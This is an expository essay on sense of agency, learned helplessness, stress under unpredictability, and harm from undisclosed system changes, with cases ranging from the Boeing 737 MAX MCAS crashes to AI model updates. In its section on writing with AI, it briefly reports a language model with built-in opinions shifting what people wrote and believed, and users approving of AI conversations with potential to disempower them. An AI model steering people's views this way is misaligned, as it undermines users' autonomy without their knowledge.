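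The comparator model alone would predict a steady decline in felt control as help increased. Ueda and colleagues suggest that, at low levels of help, people could not tell exactly where their own movements would have put the cursor, so they took good results as a sign of control. The mismatch became obvious only when the help was very strong. They also describe an earlier study in which computer assistance raised felt control even when people knew they were being helped.

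A robot arm had the opposite effect. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people steer an arm towards objects with a joystick. The arm moved in a direction that mixed the person's command with the robot's own:

direction = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command.

At α = 0 the person had full control of the direction, and at α = 1 the robot did. As α rose, the arm took shorter paths and people felt less in control.

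A difference between the two tasks might explain this. The target had only one correct position for the cursor at any moment, so the computer always moved the cursor towards where the person wanted it. People can reach for a can by several routes, but the robot kept to a straight line. Collier and colleagues found that people reported less control the more the arm's direction differed from their command, as the comparator model predicts. Help with a caseworker's arithmetic may therefore feel very different from help that changes the order in which she works through a claim.

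Collier and colleagues also let participants set α themselves with a dial. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in more than half of the trials, but the dial started at 0.5, so the default may have influenced their choices. They also describe a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, who needed less effort with a fully autonomous arm but were, on average, more satisfied with manual control.

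### Felt control and risk

In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested whether these feelings affect behaviour. Students inflated a balloon on a screen and earned money for each pump, but lost what that balloon had earned if it burst. Pumping more therefore usually means taking more risk.

In the first experiment, 55 students averaged 17.0 pumps on balloons that didn't burst when they pumped by hand, and 14.8 when the computer kept pumping until they stopped it. In the second, the computer did all the later pumping, and the amount of control the 43 students had over how it started varied. They rated their control at 5.1 out of 7 when they chose both the key and the moment, and at 3.8 when the computer started by itself. They also pumped slightly less at the highest level of automation (20.5) than when they chose the moment but not the key (21.7).

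The third experiment varied how reliably a system warned 51 students when the balloon was about half full. The warning appeared on 20%, 50% or 80% of balloons. Students felt more in control with the most reliable system than with the least reliable one (3.9 against 3.5) and pumped further (37.4 against 32.5).

Chen and Zhang conclude that automation changes risk-taking partly by changing the sense of agency. That is possible, but they measured the sense of agency without manipulating it separately, and some of the results have simpler explanations. Someone who must interrupt a running pump may stop early in case they react too slowly. The warnings came at 45% to 55% of the balloon's capacity, so a student warned after 20 pumps could work out that the balloon would burst between pump 36 and pump 45, and safely pump further. Reliable warnings may have made students feel more in control because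 they were better able to decide when to stop.

Reliability doesn't always have this effect. Chen and Zhang report that Vantrepotte and colleagues (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, found a stronger sense of agency with a less reliable system. Chen and Zhang suggest that the type of error explains why their own result differed. The system in the 2023 study gave false alarms, which may have made people think harder about each decision, whereas Chen and Zhang's system failed to give warnings.

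### Giving instructions to a computer

People who use AI assistants often say what they want and let the assistant carry it out. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports experiments on a simple version of this without an AI model. In the second experiment, participants pressed a left or right arrow key, a computer voice repeated the direction, and a game character moved that way to win or lose points. In other rounds, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

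Participants showed binding between their key press and the voice, but not between the voice and the character's movement. Whether they or the computer chose the direction had no detectable effect on binding. Yet participants mostly judged that they had caused the movement when they had chosen its direction, and that they had not when the computer had chosen it.

In this case, participants' considered judgement matched the facts better than the indirect measure did. The method may partly explain the missing binding, because the second interval began with the computer's voice rather than with an action by the participant. Didion and colleagues recommend that designers prompt people to reflect on what their instructions caused, instead of relying on an immediate feeling of responsibility, but they did not test such prompts.

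### Writing with AI

Writers who use AI assistants often base their sense of control on what they can still do. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), most participants felt strong ownership of their text because they could write it themselves and did not feel nudged. Some writers in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) felt in control simply because they could keep their usual way of working. One felt "obviously still in control" after deleting a few sentences. However, *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025), a review of this research, cites evidence that autocomplete suggestions can threaten writers' autonomy.

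Deleting an AI's sentences gives a writer control over the wording, but the AI may already have influenced the argument. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which a language model with built-in opinions shifted both what people wrote and the attitudes they reported afterwards.

In an experiment by Su and colleagues, 398 people wrote essays about the four-day working week. Those with a standard chatbot copied 47% of their final essay word for word from the AI, on average. Others had an assistant that would not draft text until they had stated a position and given an argument for it, and they copied 27%. These writers copied less even though they sent the AI more than twice as many requests.

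The essays show little sign that AI narrowed the range of what people wrote. On a measure of how widely essays differ in meaning, those written with the standard chatbot scored 0.188 and those written without AI scored 0.179, while 100 essays written by the AI alone scored only 0.065. But the chatbot users' essays were closer in content to the AI's than the unaided essays were. AI can therefore shift what a group writes toward its own content while the group's essays remain varied, and an individual writer would have trouble noticing the shift.

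### Why the feeling and the facts come apart

A placebo button can make people feel in control when they aren't. It lights up or clicks when someone presses it, but has no effect on the thing it is supposed to control. The press produces the response the person predicted, and if the outcome they wanted then happens anyway, they can easily believe they caused it. *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* describes a related effect, in which people felt more control over an automated object if it responded to their action in a way unrelated to the task. Didion and colleagues mention evidence of a similar pattern in gamblers, who bet more when they start the bet themselves, though the odds are the same.

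Magicians use a subtler version called forcing, in which they steer a spectator towards a particular card while the spectator feels free to take any of them. Toida points out that binding concerns the link between an action and its result, whereas forcing influences the earlier choice of what to do. The spectator reaches for a card and gets that card, so the comparator detects no mismatch. It also detects none when a caseworker picks from a list of awards that her software has already narrowed.

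People feel less in control when they can see that their options are restricted. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* reports an experiment in which the sense of agency was strongest when people had the most options and weakest when they had only one. This feeling offers little protection when people do not know which options are missing. People may even welcome losing some control. Sharma and colleagues found that users tended to approve of AI conversations with more potential to disempower them.

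A choice can be influenced and still be a person's own. Toida notes that the order of options, defaults and other people's opinions affect almost every decision, so if agency required freedom from all influence, people would have hardly any. For the caseworker, the missing awards matter if one of them was right for the claimant. Toida also distinguishes three beliefs that a single question about control combines: that I decided, that I could have chosen otherwise, and that nobody steered me. The caseworker could sincerely hold all three beliefs and be wrong about the last.

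People can also have control without feeling it. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes research in which people felt less agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves. Distance and delay probably have a similar effect in offices. An official who changes how the software estimates income may alter thousands of awards months later and feel less responsible for them than a caseworker feels for the one she just signed.

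### Talk of a "crisis of agency"

In May 2026, The Atlantic's *AI Is Causing a Crisis of Agency* described a widespread feeling of losing control as people move into more passive roles. Its examples include software developers who feel that coding tools are eroding their skills, and readers who suspected that a chatbot had written a prize-winning short story. The essay presents the AI boom as a social experiment that raises the question of what humans are for.

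The essay is useful as testimony that some people experience AI as a loss of control, and it describes what that is like. It also points to a gap in the experiments, which measure how people feel about a single key press, balloon or text. Someone can feel fully in control of every request she sends to a chatbot and still feel that she has no say in how AI is changing her profession.

These examples cannot show how common the feeling is, whether it has grown or whether AI caused it. They can't establish that people have lost actual control either, since people can feel more or less in control than they are. The examples also involve different losses. The developers worry about their capacity, while the readers of the short story worry about whether they can trust what they read. To find out whether felt control is declining, researchers would need to ask comparable groups the same questions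 over several years, with separate questions about people's own tools, their work and the institutions that make decisions about them.

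## How uncontrollable and unpredictable events produce helplessness and stress

People who repeatedly find that their actions make no difference may stop acting, even after their actions start to matter again. Psychologists call this passivity, and the distress that comes with it, learned helplessness. Because people can feel more or less in control than they are, research on helplessness starts from an objective measure of control.

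### Measuring control

Contingency is the chance of an outcome if a person acts, minus its chance if the person does not:

contingency = P(outcome if one acts) − P(outcome if one does not).

Suppose working long hours raises an employee's chance of a good monthly rating from 0.3 to 0.8, a contingency of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Her employer then changes the rating formula without telling anyone, and her chance becomes 0.5 whether she stays late or goes home. The contingency is now zero, though she still gets a good rating in about half of all months.

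She may not notice the change for a long time. If she works long hours in half of the months, her share of good ratings falls only from 55% (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) to 50%. If she always works long hours, it falls from 80% to 50%, but she cannot tell whether her hours still help because she never sees what happens when she goes home on time.

*Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) defines an outcome as uncontrollable only if nothing a person can do, or refrain from doing, changes its probability. By this definition, the employee may still have some control after the change, since the new formula might reward something else, such as answering messages quickly. But she cannot use this control unless she discovers what the new formula rewards.

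### The 1967 experiment

Events people cannot control are often bad in themselves, so it is hard to show that lacking control is also harmful. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, separated the effect of lacking control from the effect of the event in an experiment on 24 dogs, split into three groups of eight.

On the first day, dogs in one group received 64 electric shocks while strapped into a hammock, and could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. A second group received the same number of shocks, each lasting as long as the first group's average for that trial, but pressing the panel did nothing. A third group received no shocks. A day later, each dog had ten trials in a box with two compartments. In each trial, the lights dimmed and a shock followed ten seconds later. The dog could avoid or escape the shock by jumping over a barrier.

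| First day | Average time to jump, out of a maximum of 60 seconds | Dogs that failed to escape in at least 9 of 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks the dog could end | 27.0 | 0 of 8 |
| Matching shocks the dog could not end | 48.2 | 6 of 8 |
| No shocks | 25.9 | 1 of 8 |

Of the two groups that received shocks, only the dogs without control did badly, so the shocks alone did not cause the failure. Seligman and Maier had removed two dogs that never learned to use the panel, which could have made the group with control look better than it was, but one of them later escaped normally in the box and the other was too ill to test.

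Seligman and Maier concluded that the dogs had learned that nothing they did would end a shock, and still expected this when they were put in the box. By 1976 they described three effects: animals made fewer attempts to escape, had trouble learning from an attempt that worked, and showed more signs of fear and distress. The dogs were physically able to jump. When the experimenter opened a door on the far side at the end of a session, a dog that had sat through repeated shocks would often jump the barrier to get out.

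Inescapable shocks made most dogs helpless, but not all. Of about 150 dogs that received them between 1965 and 1969, roughly a third later learned to escape shocks as well as dogs that had never been shocked. About 5% of dogs without earlier shocks failed to learn to escape. Maier and Seligman suspected that the dogs' experiences before they reached the laboratory explained these differences.

### How people explain their failures

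Psychologists soon tried the same design on people, using loud noise instead of shocks. In Hiroto (1974), some students could stop the noise by pressing a button four times, while for others the button did nothing. All the students could then stop a second noise by moving a lever from one side of a box to the other, but most of those who had been unable to stop the first noise sat and listened to the second.

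A dog does not wonder whether other dogs could have stopped the shock, but a student may well wonder whether other students could have stopped the noise. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1985), in *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, a paper first published in 1978, revised the theory to allow for this. They argued that the effects of failure depend on how people explain it, and distinguished three features of an explanation:

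| What the explanation concerns | The employee might think | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Herself or her circumstances | "I am bad at this job" or "the ratings are unfair" | Blaming herself lowers her self-esteem |
| Something lasting or temporary | "They will never value my work" or "it was a bad month" | A lasting cause makes her expect failure next time too |
| Many situations or only one | "Effort never pays" or "this formula ignores hours" | A general cause makes her give up in other parts of life |

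An unannounced change seems likely to encourage the more damaging explanations, in which people blame themselves. An employee who does not know that the formula changed may attribute a lower rating to her own performance, especially if she cannot compare ratings with colleagues. If long hours no longer raise anyone's rating, learning this from colleagues might spare her some self-doubt, but it would not by itself make her hours count again.

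Abramson and colleagues proposed the revision without new tests of it. They showed that it fitted experiments the older theory struggled to explain, but those experiments had helped to shape the revision. They also applied the word "helplessness" to people who correctly expect that their actions won't change the outcome, such as a father who gives up trying to cure a child's incurable disease.

### Learning control instead of helplessness

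The effects of inescapable shock usually lasted only two or three days, which is surprisingly short if the animals had learned that they had no control, as the original theory claimed. In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, Maier and Seligman (2016) concluded that their original theory was backwards. They argued that passivity is the default response to prolonged adversity and that animals learn that they do have control.

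*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the evidence, most of which comes from male rats that can stop shocks to the tail by turning a wheel. Prolonged shock activates the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of brainstem cells that release serotonin. This release inhibits escape and increases fear. If the rat can stop the shock, part of its prefrontal cortex detects that turning the wheel works and dampens the brainstem response.

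Two experiments support this account particularly well. When researchers switched off the relevant part of the cortex, rats still learned to turn the wheel and stop the shocks, but later behaved as if they had never had control. When researchers activated the same area in rats that could not stop the shocks, those rats later escaped normally. The account also explains why the effect is short-lived, since the prolonged release of serotonin leaves the brainstem cells oversensitive for only a few days.

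Control does not protect against every effect of stress. It did not reduce rats' hormonal response to shock, and in female rats it did not prevent the later fear and poor escape, apparently because they learned to turn the wheel through a brain system for habits instead of the one that tracks what an action achieves. Nobody knows whether men and women differ in the same way, so the rat circuitry is a weak basis for claims about people in general.

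### What helps people recover

If passivity is the default, recovery depends more on learning that some action works than on unlearning helplessness. Rest may end the short-lived effects of one bad episode, but it doesn't show that any action works. *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog* (Seligman, Maier and Geer, 1968) reports that helpless dogs began to escape again after experimenters repeatedly forced them to make the movement that ended the shock.

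Experiencing control seems to help people too. Abramson and colleagues describe a study in which people heard inescapable noise, solved either four or twelve problems, and then escaped noise normally. In another study, by Teasdale, recalling past successes changed how people explained a failure as much as a real success did, but only the real success reversed their helplessness. *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli*, a brain-imaging study, found that people did less to avoid a new unpleasant sound after repeated exposure to sounds they could not control. They recovered when a later task gave them control.

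An employer who has changed a rating formula may want to repair the damage. Telling employees that their efforts count may change what they believe about last year's ratings but still leave them passive. If Teasdale's finding holds outside the laboratory, letting them see a rating improve within a week because of something they did should work better.

Earlier control can also protect against later helplessness. In a second experiment in 1967, dogs that had first learned to escape in the box pressed the panel more often during inescapable shocks the next day, and still escaped normally afterwards. In male rats, having control in adolescence protected against the effects of inescapable shock 56 days later, in adulthood. Baratta and colleagues infer that therapy and education should teach people to work out which actions produce which results instead of drilling habits, though they call the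 step from rats to people speculative.

### Unpredictable is not the same as uncontrollable

An event is unpredictable if people cannot tell whether or when it will happen, and uncontrollable if nothing they can do changes how likely it is. A worker who receives a fixed rota a month ahead can predict their shifts but not control them. If a manager instead calls each morning with a shift that the worker can refuse without penalty, the worker controls whether they work but cannot predict when they will be needed. Laws that require advance notice of shifts, such as Seattle's, mainly make shifts more predictable.

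The hidden change to the rating formula reduces both control and predictability for an employee who always works late. Her hours no longer affect her rating, and her chance of a good one has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5, so she can do no better than guess which rating she will get. If the employer instead announced that everybody would get a bad rating this year, she could predict her rating but not change it.

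Uncontrollability and unpredictability are easily confused in experiments. A dog that ends a shock by pressing a panel also knows when the shock will end, so its advantage might come from prediction rather than control. *Dissociation in Effective Treatment and Behavioral Phenotype*, a review of research on rats, notes evidence that unpredictability may cause the later problems. However, Maier and Seligman reported in 1976 that dogs became helpless whether or not a signal preceded each inescapable shock. In the usual procedure, every shock also lasted exactly five seconds, so its end was predictable. Unpredictability therefore seems unlikely to explain all of the effect in dogs, though it could contribute.

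### A button nobody pressed

The psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer found that people exposed to unpredictable, uncontrollable noise tended to do worse on tasks after the noise stopped, even if they had coped while it lasted. Glass and Singer told some participants that they could stop the noise with a button, but that the experimenters would prefer they didn't. These participants did not press the button and heard the same noise as everyone else, yet they had smaller after-effects.

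Since nobody pressed the button, the benefit must have come from believing that they could. A procedure that people rarely need, such as a way to stop an automated payment, could therefore reduce stress even when nobody uses it. However, a button that did nothing would presumably have comforted people just as well until somebody pressed it. An organisation could similarly reduce stress by advertising an appeals process that never changes a decision, without giving people any more agency.

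Making noise predictable or giving people control over it reduces its after-effects, but a demanding task can produce similar ones, so they do not always reflect a loss of control. In one field study, people who had just done a demanding task were less likely to help a woman look for a contact lens, which mental fatigue could explain. A worker who comes home drained after a day of changing instructions may therefore be tired from keeping up with them rather than helpless.

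### Stress when a shock is a coin toss

de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, studied unpredictability while leaving people no control at all. In each of 320 trials, 45 participants saw one of two rocks on a screen and guessed whether a snake was under it. If there was a snake, they received a painful shock to the hand. Correct guesses earned five pence each but did not affect the number of shocks, and the researchers told participants so.

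The chance of a snake under each rock changed every 26 to 38 trials, without warning. Sometimes one rock hid a snake 90% of the time, and sometimes either rock was as likely as the other to hide one. The researchers used each person's guesses to estimate how likely that person thought a shock was, then calculated the uncertainty as

uncertainty = *p* × (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the believed chance of a shock. Uncertainty is zero if the person is sure either way, 0.09 if *p* is 0.9, and highest, at 0.25, if *p* is 0.5.

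People reported the most stress when uncertainty was highest, after allowing for the shocks they had just received. Their pupils were also wider and their skin conducted electricity better, both signs of arousal. So an even chance of a shock was more stressful than a near-certain one. People's beliefs about the odds predicted their stress better than the true odds did.

The stress may have been useful. Participants whose stress followed uncertainty more closely guessed better (a correlation of 0.37), perhaps because being alert helped them notice when the odds changed. But nobody could avoid a shock by guessing correctly, and the session was short. de Berker and colleagues do not claim that stress lasting months works the same way. Participants who reported more stress in their lives behaved as if the odds were less stable, but this correlation cannot show whether an unstable life had taught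 them to expect change.

### From the laboratory to the institution

Uncontrollable events produce helplessness in people less reliably than the early studies suggested. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that helplessness carried over from one kind of task to another. Students who had heard inescapable noise failed to solve anagrams, and students given insoluble problems failed to escape noise. But *A Translational Paradigm to Study the Effects of Uncontrollable Stress in Humans* (Meine, Schüler and colleagues, 2020) reports mixed results from using modern methods to adapt the dog experiment for people.

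The first of two studies compared about 80 people who were exposed to controllable stress, matching uncontrollable stress or no stress. Control made no detectable difference to their later mood or their behaviour in an escape test. In the second study, with 98 people, those without control felt more helpless during the stress, but their mood afterwards worsened no more than that of people who had control. In the later escape test, they became more active but their activity was less effective, which looks more like agitation than giving up.

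People's beliefs about their control may matter more than their actual control. Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, repeated a version of the experiment with 168 people who rated their control five times. These ratings predicted how people felt afterwards, even after accounting for whether they had been able to stop the stress. The direction of cause is uncertain, because people who are already upset may rate their control lower.

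*Human response to environmental noise*, a survey of 1,015 people exposed to aircraft noise, found that some harmful effects depended more on how much control people thought they had than on how loud the noise was. This fits the theory that lack of control causes stress, but poor health or little money might make people feel less control over everything, including the noise, and might also explain some of the harm.

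The short duration of the effect in animals is another reason for caution. Five of the six dogs that had failed in the 1967 experiment failed again a week later, but by then they had also been through ten more shock trials in the same box. An earlier experiment had found no effect after 48 hours. An institution can repeat the experience, with a bad rating each month or a new demand each week. This could make the effects last far longer, but the laboratory studies do not show whether it does.

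People in institutions also have more options than a dog restrained in a hammock. The psychologists Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm argued in 1975 that people who expect control first react to losing it with anger and extra effort, and become passive only once they are convinced that effort is useless. The night operators Bainbridge described were resisting when they switched off the automatic control, as were the Polish counsellors who chose answers to get the profile they wanted. Other people leave, complain to a union or do the minimum. People may also resign themselves to a rule they dislike and put their energy into their family, without the learning problems or distress that helplessness involves.

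### Telling helplessness from a correct judgment

If a company changes its rating formula so that long hours no longer improve an employee's rating, she is right to stop working late. Her passivity is evidence that she has lost control over her rating, but it doesn't show that her reasoning is faulty. To show learned helplessness, researchers would first have to establish that she could still do something to improve her rating.

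It would also have to be worth the effort. If *V* is the value of a good rating and *c* is the cost of working late, long hours pay if

contingency × *V* > *c*.

Suppose the employer restores the old formula, so the contingency is 0.5 again, and a good rating brings a bonus of €200. Working long hours then earns her an average of €100 more a month. If she values her lost evenings at €120, she is better off going home. The same reasoning applies to people who pay a mistaken demand from the state, as some did under Robodebt, Australia's automated debt scheme, because challenging it would cost them more than the debt.

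If she values her evenings at only €60 and still goes home, the reason could be helplessness or distrust. An employer that secretly changed the formula once may do so again, so she has good reason to wait for proof. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, a 2025 review, suggests that past failures can make people less objective in judging whether effort is worthwhile. But a year of ratings that didn't reflect her hours is also evidence, and even a perfectly rational person would need several months of better results to outweigh it.

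Researchers could compare employees who lacked control over their ratings with employees who had equally bad ratings under a formula they understood and could influence. Both groups would then see the same results under the restored formula. If the group that had lacked control learned more slowly that effort improves ratings, this would suggest that disappointment over bad ratings wasn't the only cause. Distrust could still explain the difference, since only that group has a reason to doubt the employer.

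Workers' behaviour in an unrelated setting is better evidence of helplessness, because they can learn little from their employer's conduct about whether effort will succeed elsewhere. Studies of children exposed to noise use a simple version of this test. *The Effects of Noise on Cognitive Performance and Helplessness in Childhood* describes giving a child an unsolvable puzzle, then a solvable one, and recording whether the child gives up on the second within four minutes. A child might still give up because they reasonably suspect that the same adult has given them another unsolvable puzzle.

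An experiment by Roth and Kubal, which Abramson and colleagues describe, largely avoided this problem. Students failed at a task and then went to what they thought was a separate experiment in the same building. Those told that the first task was a good predictor of college grades did worse in the second experiment than those told it was just an experiment in learning. Students' doubt about their own ability can more easily explain that difference than distrust of the first experimenter.

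Albert Bandura pointed out in 1977 that people who give up because they doubt their own ability need to build skill and confidence, whereas people who give up because their surroundings do not respond to their efforts need those surroundings to change. A course in resilience might help the employee if she has wrongly concluded that she is bad at her job, but it would not change a formula that leaves out her work.

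## When a system people rely on changes without their knowing

People can lose control of an outcome even when their actions still affect it, because they may be acting on outdated knowledge. Researchers use the term *mental model* for a person's working idea of how a system behaves, including when to trust it. People build these models mostly by using the system. Over a year, a caseworker might learn that the benefits office's software estimates income well for people with steady jobs and badly for seasonal workers. She then quickly approves claims from people with steady jobs and works out seasonal workers' claims by hand.

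Suppose the supplier replaces the software overnight and tells nobody. The new version handles seasonal work correctly but underestimates the income of people with two jobs. The caseworker keeps recalculating seasonal workers' claims, which no longer need it, and approves wrong awards for people with two jobs because she has no reason to doubt them. She still has her skills and authority and isn't being careless, but what she knew about the software is no longer true.

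### Surprises in the cockpit

Pilots have long dealt with a milder form of this problem. An airliner's automation has many modes, such as holding an altitude or following a programmed route, and the same control can do different things in different modes. *Mode confusion* means believing the automation is in one mode when it is in another. In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings, who studied how pilots work with automation, helped establish the term *automation surprise* for cases where automation does something its user did not expect.

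Some cockpit automation modes change without a command from the pilot. Sarter and Woods report in *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation* that these changes surprised pilots when the system had reached a target or was protecting the aircraft. *Team Play with a Powerful and Independent Agent*, a simulator study of the more advanced Airbus A320, found that such surprises persisted. It also found more opportunities for pilots to intervene late or not at all, possibly because the A320's systems act more independently and affect one another more. The study treats these errors as a breakdown in coordination between people and machines rather than simply as pilot error.

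Pilots often miss mode changes even though the cockpit screen displays them. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes Boeing research in which pilots missed 30–40% of mode changes, although a green box appeared briefly around each one. Since trained pilots miss this many notices, software users are unlikely to notice emails about updates more reliably.

### What Boeing left out of the manual

The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had a more serious problem, because their manuals did not mention a system they needed to understand. The MAX was a new version of an older aircraft, and its larger engines, mounted in a different position, made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal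 stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

The fullest public account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS operate at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. A few hours later, a senior Boeing pilot asked the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for permission to delete MCAS from the flight crew manual. The pilot described it as "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that crews would not notice it, and said it worked only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. The staff found no evidence showing whether the pilot knew about the redesign.

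Boeing expected pilots to treat any MCAS malfunction as a *runaway stabiliser*, a known fault in which the stabiliser keeps moving by itself, and to cut the power to its motor. It assumed they would respond within four seconds. On this view, pilots had to recognise the effect but didn't need to know which program had caused it. That is reasonable in general, since nobody can memorise every program in an aircraft. Boeing also had a commercial motive. A 2013 email recorded a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function to avoid extra certification requirements and pilot training.

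The principle failed because a malfunctioning MCAS did not look like a runaway stabiliser. It stopped when pilots countered it with the electric switches that adjust the stabiliser, and could start again five seconds later. The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and messages about airspeed and altitude. In the earlier 737s that pilots had learned to fly, pulling back on the control column interrupted any electric nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but Boeing had disabled this safeguard while MCAS was operating, so the habit no longer worked.

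### Two crashes and a flight that landed

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with a replacement sensor whose readings were wrong by 21 degrees. The pilots struggled against repeated nose-down movements until a third pilot, in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening and told them to cut the power to the stabiliser. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. After landing, the captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention cutting the power.

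The next morning, another crew flew the same aircraft as Lion Air Flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept countering it with the electric switches, then handed over to the first officer, who did not counter it enough. The force needed on the control column rose above 100 pounds, and the pilots could no longer hold the nose up. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard.

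On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 began giving false readings soon after takeoff from Addis Ababa. MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people aboard. This crash and the Lion Air Flight 610 crash in October 2018 killed 346 people in total.

Official inquiries distinguished the faulty design from the failure to tell pilots about it. Indonesia's investigators counted both among the causes of the first crash, according to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019). Their list of contributing factors, which World of Aviation reproduces, has separate entries for MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and for the lack of guidance in manuals and training. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* notes that one investigator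 said the crash would not have happened without all nine factors.

The House committee's staff likewise listed the design under "faulty" assumptions and the silence under a "culture of concealment". Under concealment, they also included Boeing's failure to disclose that an alert did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. The alert should have appeared when the two sensors disagreed. Boeing knew about the problem by August 2017 but did not acknowledge it publicly until after the first crash. Without the alert, the Lion Air crews could not report it, and mechanics lacked a clue that could have led them to the sensor.

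The design seems the more basic of the two faults. If MCAS had compared both sensors and shut itself off when they disagreed, pilots would not have had to counteract it. The crew on 28 October also survived without having heard of MCAS, though they had the help of a third pilot. But by not telling pilots about the system, Boeing made it harder for them to compensate for the faulty design.

The second crash shows the limits of telling people about a change. Boeing sent airlines information about MCAS after the first crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) called it misleading for Ethiopia's investigators to cite a lack of documentation, because airlines had had this information for four months. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* adds that regulators required written instructions but no formal training, and that the NTSB thought the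 crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Ethiopia's investigators concluded that recovery was impossible without a suitable procedure or training, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

Whoever is right, written notice did not prevent the crash. Pilots who have read about a fault may still fail to recognise it among several alarms. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the situation "catastrophic".

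### When a more accurate version makes people do worse

MCAS did harm by malfunctioning, but a hidden change can also do harm when the new version is better on average. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and over a year the doctor learns to trust it for elderly patients. Its developer then replaces it with one that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. Because the doctor doesn't know this, they may now make the wrong decision for some of those patients.

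Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = answers both versions get right ÷ answers the old version got right.

Suppose the old version gets 80 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 85. The new version corrects 15 old errors but gets 10 formerly correct cases wrong. It keeps 70 of the 80 correct answers, so its compatibility is 70/80, or 0.875. Someone who saw only that accuracy had risen by five points would not know about the ten new errors.

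Bansal and colleagues tested whether this matters by having online workers play a game in which they decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI. The right answers were random, so players could not learn the task itself, only when the AI tended to be wrong, for example about blue squares. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Players could also have the game work out the right answer, for no gain or loss. At 80% accuracy, always accepting the advice would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so players had to know when to trust it.

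Halfway through 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%. If the update introduced new errors, players did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate AI, because they had to relearn when to trust the updated one. If the update only removed errors, they did better.

The game's payments show why, when applied to the example of 100 cases:

| | Earnings per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Old version, and the player knows where it fails | 80 × 4 = 320 cents |
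| New version, but the player still trusts it in the same 80 cases | 70 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 120 cents |
| New version, after the player has learned where it fails | 85 × 4 = 340 cents |

The player loses 200 cents per 100 cases until they learn the new pattern, then gains 20 per 100. If learning it took 100 cases, they would need another 1,000 to make up the loss. Real players learn gradually, so they would lose less, but if a company updates its system every few months, its users could never recover their losses.

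The study used a simple game with small stakes. It also did not compare players who were warned about the update with players who were not, so it cannot show how much a warning would help.

New errors seem to be common in practice. Bansal and colleagues trained prediction systems on 200 examples and again on 5,000, for three tasks: predicting reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. The larger training set always improved performance, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. One system for predicting hospital deaths got 60% of its formerly correct cases wrong. Ordinary training ignores what the previous version got right, so Bansal and colleagues added a penalty:

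total penalty = ordinary penalty for errors + λ × penalty for errors on cases the old version got right.

A higher λ makes the new version preserve more of the old version's correct answers. Compatibility improved at first with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could require a larger loss. That loss may harm someone other than the user. If the benefits office insisted on preserving every correct award, it might have to keep some errors about seasonal workers for the convenience of its caseworkers.

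The score also counts every formerly correct answer equally, although new errors do harm only where people rely on the system. If the caseworker already calculated all claims from people with two jobs by hand, new errors in those claims would not mislead her. Bansal and colleagues address this with a second definition, which counts only the cases in which a particular user trusts the system. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) builds on the idea by fitting updates to individual users. In its tests, the benefit varied greatly between groups of users.

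### Chatbots that change overnight

Compatibility is harder to measure for a chatbot, because many requests have no single right answer. Users still learn what a chatbot is good at and how it tends to respond, and its developer can change either for millions of people at once. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes several such changes to OpenAI's ChatGPT.

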